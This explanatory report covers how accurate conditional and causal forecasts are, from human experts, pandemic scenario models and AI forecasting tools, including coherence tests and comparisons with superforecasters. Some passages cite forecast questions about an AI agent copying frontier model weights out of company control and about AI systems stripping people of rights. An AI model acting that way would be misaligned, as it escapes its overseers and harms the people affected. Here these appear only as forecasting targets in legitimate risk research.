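The average of the 208 professors' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, where 1 would be a perfect match. This average forecast was off by 5% of the average score, while individual experts were typically off by 8%, and it beat 96% of them. Much of the error in a single forecast is particular to the expert who made it. One may be too optimistic about praise and another too pessimistic, so averaging partly cancels their errors. Most governments can't poll 208 professors, but averaging just five forecasts gave a large improvement.

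In DellaVigna and Pope's study, more senior and more widely cited experts were no more accurate than the other experts, and perhaps slightly less. Experts who had written about a particular kind of incentive predicted its effect no better than the others did. When asked who would forecast best, the experts favored highly cited researchers.

DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed students and online workers, and here the results depended on what counted as a good forecast. The online workers were much worse than the experts at predicting how many points people would score. But they were just as good at predicting which treatments would do better than others. The average of the online workers' forecasts put the 15 treatments almost exactly in order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, against 0.83 for the experts' average. (Individuals in both groups managed only about 0.4.)

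Forecasters can easily rank policies correctly while misjudging the size of their effects. If three treatments produce 1,700, 1,900 and 2,100 points, someone who guesses 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 has ranked them perfectly but underestimated each by 700. Those forecasts would help a tax office choose among three reminder letters that cost the same, but they would be a poor guide to whether to send letters at all, because that depends on whether the extra revenue exceeds the postage.

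This experiment was an unusually easy test because the treatments were similar and the outcome was a single number. The forecasters had also seen three results from the same task, and policymakers rarely have such benchmarks.

Across many studies, even ranking policies turns out to be harder. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collected 104 papers containing human forecasts of research results. It took pairs of policies tested on the same outcome and checked how often forecasters had picked the better one. It tried six ways of turning a group's forecasts into a choice, including the mean, the median and a simple vote. Some of these beat a coin toss, a much weaker result than a rank correlation of 0.95.

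Economists forecast poorly in a study in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets and recorded how many came back to their owners. They predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with about $13, and 66% of those with about $94. The actual figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were right about the fullest wallets but missed the main finding, that people more often return wallets that hold more money. An organization that relied on their forecast would have seen no reason to test whether more money raises the return rate. Averaging forecasts can't help much when most forecasters share the same mistaken theory.

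### Scenarios in the pandemic

Trials rarely last as long as a national policy or involve a whole population. The Covid-19 pandemic produced a rare record of conditional forecasts at the scale of national policy. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of research teams that began in December 2020, made nearly 1.8 million projections of cases, hospitalizations and deaths for the country and its states.

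Ordinary epidemic forecasts cover the next few weeks. The Hub's projections covered 12 to 52 weeks, and nobody could predict how many people would get vaccinated or what new variants would appear over that time. The Hub therefore projected what would happen under specific assumptions about these things. In most rounds, it chose two uncertain factors and gave each an optimistic and a pessimistic value, which made four scenarios. One scenario might combine high vaccination with a fast-spreading variant, for example. Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on all four scenarios.

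Suppose a team projects 20,000 hospital admissions a week under a scenario with 80% vaccination and no new variant, and the real number is 60,000. If a new variant arrived, the projection might still have been a good one for its scenario. If no variant arrived and vaccination did reach 80%, the model was wrong. The Hub's evaluators had to separate these two kinds of failure.

Sites like Metaculus cancel a conditional question when its condition does not occur. That would not work for scenario projections, because no scenario comes true exactly. For example, vaccination might reach 78% instead of the assumed 80%. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) describes a method for deciding which projections to count, based on how close their scenarios were to what happened.

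The evaluators first removed every week after an unanticipated variant had come to cause at least half of US infections, which eliminated 79 of the 400 projected weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions with data on vaccination and the variants' characteristics, and kept the scenario or scenarios closest to reality. These "plausible scenario-weeks" made up 31% of the total. Because their assumptions were roughly right, any large error in those weeks probably came from the models.

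The scenarios had mixed success. For 14 of the 19 factors that the evaluators could check, the real value fell between the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. But new variants disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds that the Hub released to the public, arriving an average of 22 weeks into the projections (median 16). Some of that time had passed before officials saw the projections, because the Hub took about five weeks to produce and publish them from a set of scenarios. Omicron spread so fast that the Hub cancelled one round before releasing it.

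Combining the models helped a great deal. The Hub's combined projection, or ensemble, was the best or second best in 29 of 42 comparisons, and no single model came first as often. The ensemble was also less overconfident. Each projection included a range that should have contained the real number 95% of the time. A typical model's range contained it only about 40% of the time, while the ensemble's did about 79% of the time. Officials who planned for the ensemble's whole range would still have seen the real number fall outside it in about one week in five, instead of one in twenty.

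The Hub combined the models by averaging their probabilities, and it left out the most extreme values. Suppose that one model gives a range of 10,000 to 20,000 admissions and another gives 50,000 to 60,000. Averaging the probabilities gives some weight to each range and almost none to the gap between them, which preserves the disagreement between the models. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give 30,000 to 40,000, which is unlikely according to both models. The evaluators found that the Hub's method worked better than averaging the ranges.

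This evaluation has a large gap for policymakers, though. Three of the early rounds included scenarios about masks, distancing and similar measures, which were the scenarios governments had most control over, but the evaluators could not assess how closely those assumptions matched reality.

Even a perfect score would not show that a forecast of a policy's effect was right, because nobody can grade the projection for the option the government rejected. A model could accurately predict what happened under the chosen policy and still be badly wrong about the alternative.

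### Judging what would have happened

When no data can settle what would have happened otherwise, people tend to answer according to their politics. In the early 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Most conservatives thought it would, and most liberals thought it would not. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Counterfactual History* that the answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a test of political views.

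The liberal and conservative experts agreed that Reagan had nearly died in an assassination attempt in 1981, so they could easily imagine a world without his presidency. They disagreed about what would have happened in that world, which is the part a policymaker needs to know.

After a failure, US intelligence agencies try to work out what they should have done differently, and every lesson they draw assumes that a different action would have gone better. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a program that IARPA, their research agency, set up to study these judgments. According to a draft call for proposals in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*, little research had measured whether counterfactual forecasts were accurate, and there was little evidence that the lessons agencies drew from their failures were usually right.

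IARPA tested hundreds of people on complex simulations because researchers can rerun a simulation with one thing changed, which they can't do with history. Lee and colleagues test AI forecasters on a strategy game for the same reason. The competitors in IARPA's test included a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who had worked together on the tournaments that first identified superforecasters. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers says the aim was to help people learn from history.

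FOCUS could have measured how good people are at this and which methods make them better, but IARPA's summary of the finished program gives no accuracy figures, and few results have been published. The most detailed numbers come from *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster by one group of contractors (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues). They put people into teams of three and trained them on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Each team spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about how a game would have gone under different circumstances.

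The participants first studied the background and what had happened in the original game. Then they drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast. Finally, they discussed their disagreements with their teammates and revised the forecast.

The best way the researchers found to combine the three members' answers was to include each person's first forecast along with the revised one, which lowered the error score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what *actually* happened in the game raised the error score by 0.0019, a difference that could easily be chance. If that result held up, it would mean that a good record on ordinary forecasts does not identify the people to trust on counterfactual ones.

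These figures compare averaging methods with one another. They do not show how close the teams came to the right answers, or whether 12 hours of structured analysis was more accurate than a quick guess.

### Conditions that would change a forecast

Some researchers use conditional forecasts to find out which future events are worth watching, rather than to estimate the effect of a decision. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested one such method, which it calls conditional trees, on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. That question will resolve too late for anyone to wait for the answer.

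The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, and asked each what events would substantially change their estimate of the extinction risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then gave the probability of each event and said how their estimate of the risk would change if it did or did not happen.

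The institute used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to shift their view. A simple version is the average size of the shift. For example, Claude Opus 5's estimate of the chance of a disaster would rise from 8.8% to 62%, or about 53 points, if the pause law passed. But it gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its estimate would fall by about 0.8 points if the law failed. The average shift is 0.015 × 53 + 0.985 × 0.8, or about 1.6 points. An event with a 50% chance of happening that would move the estimate by 4 points either way would be worth more attention.

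The institute compared some of its questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, its own were nine times as informative on average. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away important rights from a large group of people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

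None of this measures accuracy. A question scores well if forecasters *think* the answer would change their minds. They may be wrong about that, and even if they are right, changing their minds could be a mistake. The institute suggests checking, when the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether the answers change forecasters' minds as they expected.

The results also contain the ambiguity that makes conditional forecasts risky to base decisions on. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if the loss of rights occurred as if it did not. A reader, Will Aldred, pointed out that such an event would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this particular event might not provoke a useful response. In another of its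 studies, a group that included many of the same experts said that warning shots that killed large numbers of people or did great damage would *lower* their estimate of the risk, mostly because society would react.

### Resolved conditional questions

Published figures on the accuracy of conditional forecasts are hard to find, although forecasting websites should have the most direct evidence. Since 2023, Metaculus has let users make these forecasts in pairs, one for if a condition is met and one for if it isn't, and many of the conditions have since been resolved. A table of Brier scores for the branches that occurred would show whether people are worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The research literature has much more on the accuracy of crowds' ordinary forecasts than on their conditional ones.

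The missing table would be useful, but less useful to a policymaker than it seems, because most of its scores would be for conditions that were already likely. If a law has a 1.5% chance of passing, a website would need about 67 questions like it, on average, to score one forecast of what happens if such a law passes. Bold policies are usually unlikely to be adopted, so the table would have the fewest scores for the forecasts that reformers care about most.

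It would also measure the wrong skill, since forecasters could rank first by using what they can infer from a law's passage, without knowing what the law does.

### From trials to national decisions

The evidence is strongest for forecasts of trial results. Averaging several people's forecasts of a social program's effect, then cutting the average by about half, gives a useful estimate of what a trial will find. The Social Science Prediction Platform has grown to 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions, so this evidence should keep improving.

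But a government that adopts a program usually cares about what it will do somewhere other than where it was tested, and results do not generalize well. In an earlier project, Vivalt assembled 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of program in developing countries. *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that a typical result differed from the average of similar earlier studies by almost 100%. If previous trials of a program found an average effect of 0.1 SD, a new result of zero or 0.2 SD would not be unusual. Some of that variation is noise from small studies. The rest comes from differences between places and programs, so a forecaster who predicted one trial perfectly could still be far off about the same program in another country.

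Policy effects are harder to forecast when they change over time. In the guaranteed income study, the payments reduced employment, and this effect grew until near the end of the three years. Vivalt notes that a shorter study might have led to very different conclusions. A forecaster could have predicted the first year correctly and still misjudged the policy's effect over the full three years.

Long-range forecasts did just as poorly in the longest record of forecasts about world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) summarizes Tetlock's study of 284 experts, who made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as economic growth and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Later tournaments identified much better forecasters, called superforecasters, who were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days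 ahead. But at five years, Tetlock found that hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

A forecast about a single national decision combines these difficulties. No trial has tested the pause on AI training, there is no set of similar laws to compare it with, and its effects would take years to appear. Averaging several forecasters' answers would probably still help, because individual errors cancel in much the same way whatever the subject. Halving their estimates is harder to justify, because that correction comes from studies of modest programs whose effects people tend to overestimate, and nobody has a collection of scored forecasts about national laws to work out the right correction for them.

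## How do AI systems make conditional forecasts, and do the numbers fit together?

A user who wants a conditional forecast from an AI system states an outcome and a condition. The system gathers evidence, and a language model estimates the outcome if the condition is met and if it is not. Some systems repeat this several times and average the results.

FutureSearch's *Forecast*, a guide to the company's tools, includes a policy example. The user asks by what percentage weekday traffic into downtown Chicago would fall in the first full year of a congestion charge, and lists four options. The user also supplies some context, including that about 360,000 vehicles enter the area on an average weekday. The tool gives a median for each option, with a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time:

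| Option | Median fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.0% | −4.1% to 4.0% |
| $9 all day (6am to 8pm) | 12.5% | 5.9% to 20.0% |
| $15 all day (6am to 8pm) | 17.8% | 9.0% to 27.7% |
| $9 in rush hours, otherwise free | 7.0% | 2.2% to 13.5% |

According to the medians, the $9 all-day charge would keep out about 45,000 vehicles a day. The ranges for $9 and $15 overlap a lot, but much of the uncertainty is about how Chicago's drivers respond to any charge, which affects both options in the same way. The overlap therefore doesn't mean the $15 charge could easily keep out fewer vehicles than the $9 charge. To compare the two, the city would want a range for the difference between them, which the tool doesn't give.

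*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence-gathering as a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, a calculation or a call to a specialized forecasting program. It then reads the result and chooses again, until it is ready to forecast. The simplest systems skip the loop and answer from what the model learned in training.

Software can also alter the final number. FutureSearch's ordinary yes-or-no forecasts never go below 3% or above 97%, to allow for surprises. This is sensible for most questions, but it would make a 1% risk and a 2% risk look the same, and many safety policies are meant to make differences of that size.

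### Four ways to ask

The simplest way to compare two branches is to ask about each in a separate conversation. The model then searches and makes assumptions separately for each branch, so the forecasts can differ for reasons unrelated to the policy. If repeated forecasts for one branch vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the other branch varies as much, the difference between two separate forecasts has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, enough to hide a policy effect of 3 points. Averaging ten runs per branch would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.8 points.

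Averaging can also improve accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs of a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and lowered its Brier score by 6.6%. As with human forecasters, though, averaging can't remove a mistake that every run shares.

Asking about both branches together avoids some of the noise. The tool in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* takes an outcome and a condition, forecasts the outcome with and without the condition, and gives one written explanation for both. If the two forecasts are nearly the same, the condition probably doesn't matter. The company's example is a US restriction on an AI model. A plain forecast of when the government will lift it covers a wide range of dates, because the timing depends on why the government imposed it. Officials might quickly reverse an honest mistake, but a real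 risk of foreign access could take much longer to resolve.

Joint forecasting gives a cleaner comparison, but it doesn't separate a policy's effects from what its adoption reveals about the world. For that, FutureSearch has a different tool, which adds a paragraph to the user's question telling the model to imagine that it is an adviser in the room with the decision-maker and will influence the decision. The model should forecast the outcome under each option, counting everything that follows from the choice, including other people's reactions. By default, it should also ignore what the choice would reveal.

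FutureSearch requires four things to be true before it treats the result as a causal forecast:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what would bring its members to agree, and so about the state of the world.
- The decision-maker supplies the context.
- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to consider what might happen first, such as a shock that changes everyone's mind.
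- The decision is hard to undo. If Congress can pass next month the bill it rejects today, the "no law" branch becomes partly a forecast about a delayed law.

A foundation deciding on a grant naturally meets all four. A national law fails at least the first and the last. FutureSearch's newer guide nevertheless offers the tool for government decisions. One of its examples is a US law that would require AI companies to report incidents and monitor their largest training runs in real time, and would set up an official investigator. The forecast is for the date when an AI agent first copies a near-frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a company's control. The median is August 2028 without the law and October 2029 with it. FutureSearch concludes that the law "buys about thirteen and a half months". That figure is very precise given that the ranges run from 2027 to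 2033 without the law and from 2027 to 2035 with it. The question also doesn't specify who decides, when they decide, or whether Congress could pass the law a year later.

Forecasts also depend on how much context the user gives. When a user asked FutureSearch's tool how many subscribers a business would have if it kept its price unchanged, and gave no details, the tool invented a typical business and gave a range of 660 to 22,000. Two sentences about the number of subscribers and how many join and cancel each month narrowed the range to 1,900 to 2,480. A narrower range is not always better, but here the added details replaced the model's guesses with facts the user knew.

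Users can write their own assumptions, but these replace all the defaults, so someone who writes only "assume the donation is anonymous" also removes the instruction to ignore what the choice reveals.

FutureSearch acknowledges that the method comes from practice and has no theory behind it. People give causal advice in conversation without drawing causal diagrams, so the company thought a model should be able to do the same. Its evidence is that the model's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's. Claude Opus 5's reasoning about the AI pause also looked good, yet its forecasts of 62% and 8% were useless to a legislator.

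A more systematic approach splits the forecast by background conditions. Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether one could just tell a model to answer the causal question, and they weren't enthusiastic. They pointed out that a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones by comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

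Arithmetic is probably not the weak point in AI systems' conditional forecasts. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on tables of results in which a confounder distorted a comparison. In one table, technicians had charged 500 batteries either slowly or quickly. They had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. About 60% of the slow-charged batteries stayed in good condition, but only 53% of all the batteries would have done so if every one had been charged slowly. Across ten comparisons of this kind, five of the models matched Pearl's formula every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one mistake, giving the rate in the records instead of the causal answer.

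However, Potash had told the models that the production line was the only confounder, and nobody can assure a policymaker that a known confounder is the only one. Splitting a question into parts also doesn't reliably improve the answer. In Potash's other tests, the models had to infer a background condition from evidence. An answer built up from the parts was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

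FutureSearch also tries to keep background assumptions the same across questions. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes a system that looks for common causes behind major future events and adjusts every forecast to fit them. The idea goes back to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation drew up grids showing how each future event would change the probability of the others. They filled in the grids by hand, and a grid for ten events needs 90 entries.

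### What models do without being told

FutureSearch's special instructions would be unnecessary if models noticed on their own that past decisions had shaped the evidence. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested this by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

Child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. But the records include children whose families were investigated and received services, which may have prevented another report. A model trained on all the records can therefore give a child a low risk score because services worked for similar children, and that low score then counts against offering the child those services. One solution is to train the model only on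 cases that nobody investigated. This gives the right answer if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome.

The share of responses with suitable code depended heavily on the request:

| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, setting explained | 51% | 57% | 51% |
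| Five newer models, setting explained | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The explanation was a few sentences in plain language about how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions. It didn't say what to predict or which method to use. So for the newer models, the problem was mostly that the request hadn't told them what the predictions were for. (The high figure for employment may reflect familiarity. The data come from a job-training study that is famous in research on causal inference, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had read about it.)

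Many of the newer models' responses described the problem but didn't fix it. This happened in 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses without a hint (57%). Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the predictions didn't show what would happen without an investigation, but a manager who looked only at the risk scores would miss it.

Even when the models wrote good code, they tended to omit its main caveat, which is the assumptions the method needs. When Zhang and Coston told the models to use only the untreated cases, just 21% of the newer models' responses named any of these assumptions, compared with 2% for the older models.

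These results support the idea behind FutureSearch's adviser instructions, because a short description of the decision changed what the models did. But the results come from problems with a known solution and a table of data. For a law that no country has tried, there are no treated cases to learn from.

### Language models paired with epidemic models

Some systems combine a language model, which can read a government's announcement, with an epidemic model, which can't read but can calculate how an infection will spread over the next three months. The language model has no reliable way to do that calculation.

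*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn announcements and news into a list of dated events, with each policy given a strictness between 0 and 1. A standard epidemic model then simulates how people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. The epidemic model multiplies the disease's normal rate of spread by three factors, for policy, news coverage and how careful people are being. For example, if the strictest possible lockdown would cut the rate of spread by 50%, a policy with a strictness of 0.6 multiplies the rate by 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. To estimate what an earlier lockdown would have done, a researcher changes its date and runs the epidemic model again.

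This design partly answers the Lucas critique, because people in the model become more careful as cases rise. It is also easy to audit, since a health ministry that doubts the 50% can change it and see what happens. Wang and colleagues tested the counterfactual forecasts on 27 simulated experiments with known answers, and every answer fell inside the model's range. The forecasts may be less accurate for real epidemics, because real people may not behave as the model assumes.

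*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. The language model reads public-health rules and current data and proposes measures. A separate model, trained on records of past epidemics, simulates the results, which the language model uses to improve its proposals. Memon and colleagues report that this reduced simulated hospitalizations by about 16% on average across six language models, and by up to 59%. No government tried these policies. The simulator also learned from records in which governments tightened rules because an outbreak was getting worse, so its predictions of a policy's effects may be partly confounded.

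The same division of labor could work for economic policy. A language model could turn a draft budget into tax rates and spending totals, and an economic model could estimate the effect on growth. But adding a language model does not always make forecasts more accurate. Xu and colleagues cite a study that removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that their accuracy improved or stayed the same.

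### Two rules of probability

Any system that gives several related forecasts can contradict itself. Two rules matter most for conditional forecasts. The first comes straight from the definition:

P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(X and Y)

The second, the law of total probability, makes the plain forecast an average of the two branches:

P(Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) + P(Y|not X) · P(not X)

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance that a city will adopt a congestion charge this year. It gives a 50% chance that traffic will fall by at least 10% next year if the city adopts the charge, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance of both the charge and the fall is then 0.30 × 50%, or 15%. The overall chance of the fall is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10%, or 22%. That figure must lie between the two conditional chances, so if the same system gives the fall a 60% chance when asked about it on its own, at least one of its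 numbers is wrong.

Neither rule restricts the two conditional forecasts on their own, so they can be 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, or any other pair. To check for a contradiction, a user also needs to ask for P(X) and either P(Y) or P(X and Y).

### Betting against a contradiction

Suppose that the forecaster gives 30% for the charge and 50% for the fall if the charge is adopted, but 25% for both together instead of 15%. If it had to trade at those prices, a bettor could make money without knowing anything about traffic. The ticket on both events is too expensive, so the bettor sells it and buys the two cheaper pieces:

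| Bet | Charge and fall | Charge, no fall | No charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 ticket on both for 25¢ | −75¢ | +25¢ | +25¢ |
| Buy a $1 ticket on the fall for 50¢, with a refund if there is no charge | +50¢ | −50¢ | 0 |
| Buy a 50¢ ticket on the charge for 15¢ | +35¢ | +35¢ | −15¢ |
| Total | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |

The bettor makes 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the rules of probability.

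Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this profit into a score. At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat the trick forever and make unlimited money. They therefore imagine an automated market whose prices start at the model's forecasts and move with every trade, so that the profit runs out. The score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. For the first rule, with r = P(X) · P(Y|X) and s = P(X and Y), it is

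score = −2 log(√(r · s) + √((1 − r)(1 − s))).

If r and s are equal, the score is zero. If they are 15% and 25%, it is about 0.016. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for giving two parties chances of 50% and 60% in a race that only one can win. A 10-point gap scores higher near 0% or 100%, so 1% and 11% would score about 0.057.

The researchers tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against ten rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the first rule on 41% of the questions from forecasting websites and 66% of the questions written from news articles. It failed the law of total probability a little under half the time on both sets of questions.

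Such a score can be calculated before the events happen. Paleka and colleagues also wrote questions that resolve in 2028, and could check the answers for contradictions immediately. Whether the score is a good substitute for accuracy depends on the rule. Across the models, scores on the first rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. No other rule had a correlation above 0.9. For the law of total probability, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11, so scores on that rule had almost no relationship to accuracy.

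The difference may arise partly because some rules can be satisfied without thinking about the questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys the law of total probability but breaks the first rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The high correlation is also based on a small set of models, and more capable models tend to be better at everything.

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing them with the coherent ones that a trader's bets would lead to. The new forecasts were more coherent on the rule used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more coherent on the other rules or reliably more accurate.

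### How coherent are the models of 2026?

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on stock returns. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the chances of each of 14 events on the next trading day, such as a small rise, a small fall, or either. A program then searched for the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers at once, so it could catch contradictions that checking one rule at a time would miss.

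In one particularly bad case, a model gave a 40.00% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents for each dollar of tickets by buying tickets on the two separate outcomes and selling one on the combined outcome.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, a difference of about 10%.

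Andrews and Sarkar then varied the question for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Adding irrelevant remarks could increase its incoherence about tenfold. Among the most damaging were the user's "gut" feeling that the probability was about 70% and a comment that the user felt optimistic. Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. An official could plausibly cause the same problem by mentioning that the minister is keen on a policy. Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the answers less coherent. Averaging five runs made little difference because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

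One change nearly eliminated the problem. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, what was left was about the size of rounding errors.

That study had no conditional questions about a policy and its effects. Potash's study is closer because it directly tested the law of total probability. In one item, a model reads several news sources' reports on whether a textile plant will close, along with each source's past record. It first estimates the chance of closure. Then, in separate conversations, it estimates the chance that one source is careful, the chance of closure if that source is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. The correct figures satisfy the law: 25.8% × 11.4% + 74.2% × 37.4% = 30.7%.

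GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to consistency. The probabilities they gave directly differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from those implied by their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions, which persisted when the questions were reworded. Longer reasoning did not help, as DeepSeek wrote over 30 times as much reasoning per answer as Opus 5.5 and was no more consistent.

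A large gap between a model's direct answer and the answer built from parts is a useful warning of error. In Potash's test, answers with large gaps had about two to five times the error of answers with small ones. This is partly inevitable, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the answer built from parts was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

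Repairs have improved since 2024 as well. Yuan and colleagues had their GPT-5.1 forecaster answer groups of related questions, and then trained a smaller model to read all the answers *and the reasoning behind them* before revising the numbers. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. When the smaller model saw only the numbers, the Brier score improved by just 2.7%. A contradiction often means that one line of reasoning found something the other missed, and a model can't tell which from the percentages. (The rules in this test covered opposites, complete sets of outcomes and events that imply one another, so the repair is untested on conditional forecasts.)

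Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts. It removed every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

### Coherence without knowledge

A model that answers related questions together has access to its own numbers, so it can make them fit by arithmetic. In the congestion example, any three numbers can be chosen for P(X), P(Y|X) and P(Y|not X), and the rest calculated from them. Starting with 30%, 50% and 10% gives a 15% chance that both events happen and a 22% chance that traffic falls. Starting with 90%, 5% and 60% gives 4.5% and 10.5%. Both sets are coherent, but a fall in traffic is more likely with the charge than without it in the first set, and less likely in the second.

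FutureSearch's guide includes an example of joint forecasts that fit together neatly. A couple bidding for a house wants to know the chance that the seller would accept each of four offers. With a 90-day settlement, the tool gives 48% for $566,000 and 59% for $571,000. With a 30-day settlement, the chances are 55% and 66%. The extra $5,000 adds exactly 11 points in both cases, and the faster settlement adds exactly 7 at both prices. The model probably assigned a value to each feature and added them up. This makes the four forecasts easy to compare, but it isn't evidence that an extra $5,000 would raise this seller's chance of accepting by 11 points.

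Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% has coherent beliefs. Incoherence always worsens a forecaster's score, but usually by much less than being wrong does. If a forecaster gives both parties in a two-party race a 60% chance, the average Brier score over the two forecasts is 0.26 whoever wins, and correcting both to 50% would improve it to 0.25. A forecaster who gives 90% and 10% is coherent but scores 0.81 if the underdog wins.

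Coherence checks are also weakest for policies that are unlikely to pass. Opus 5 gave the AI pause a 1.5% chance of passing and put the risk of disaster without it at 8%. By the law of total probability, the plain forecast should then be between 7.9%, if disaster were impossible under a pause, and 9.4%, if it were certain. A plain forecast near 8% or 9% is therefore close to coherent with almost any forecast of the risk under a pause.

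## How accurate are AI forecasts of what an intervention will do?

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, and their accuracy can be judged only by what happens. AI forecasters have their longest record on plain forecasts, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by a certain date, because thousands of these questions resolve every year.

As recently as October 2025, the best human forecasters were more accurate than the best language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

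It took about nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and has several models make a forecast. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the actual one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal skill but don't prove it, and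 the institute says they fit that explanation better than an AI lead.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, soon disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. To compare those forecasts with newer ones from AI systems, the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty, and it admits that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

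The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's usually work in teams and revise as news arrives. A government that hires superforecasters gets a team, and research has found that teams beat individuals. The same objection will apply to any new round of forecasts that keeps this format.

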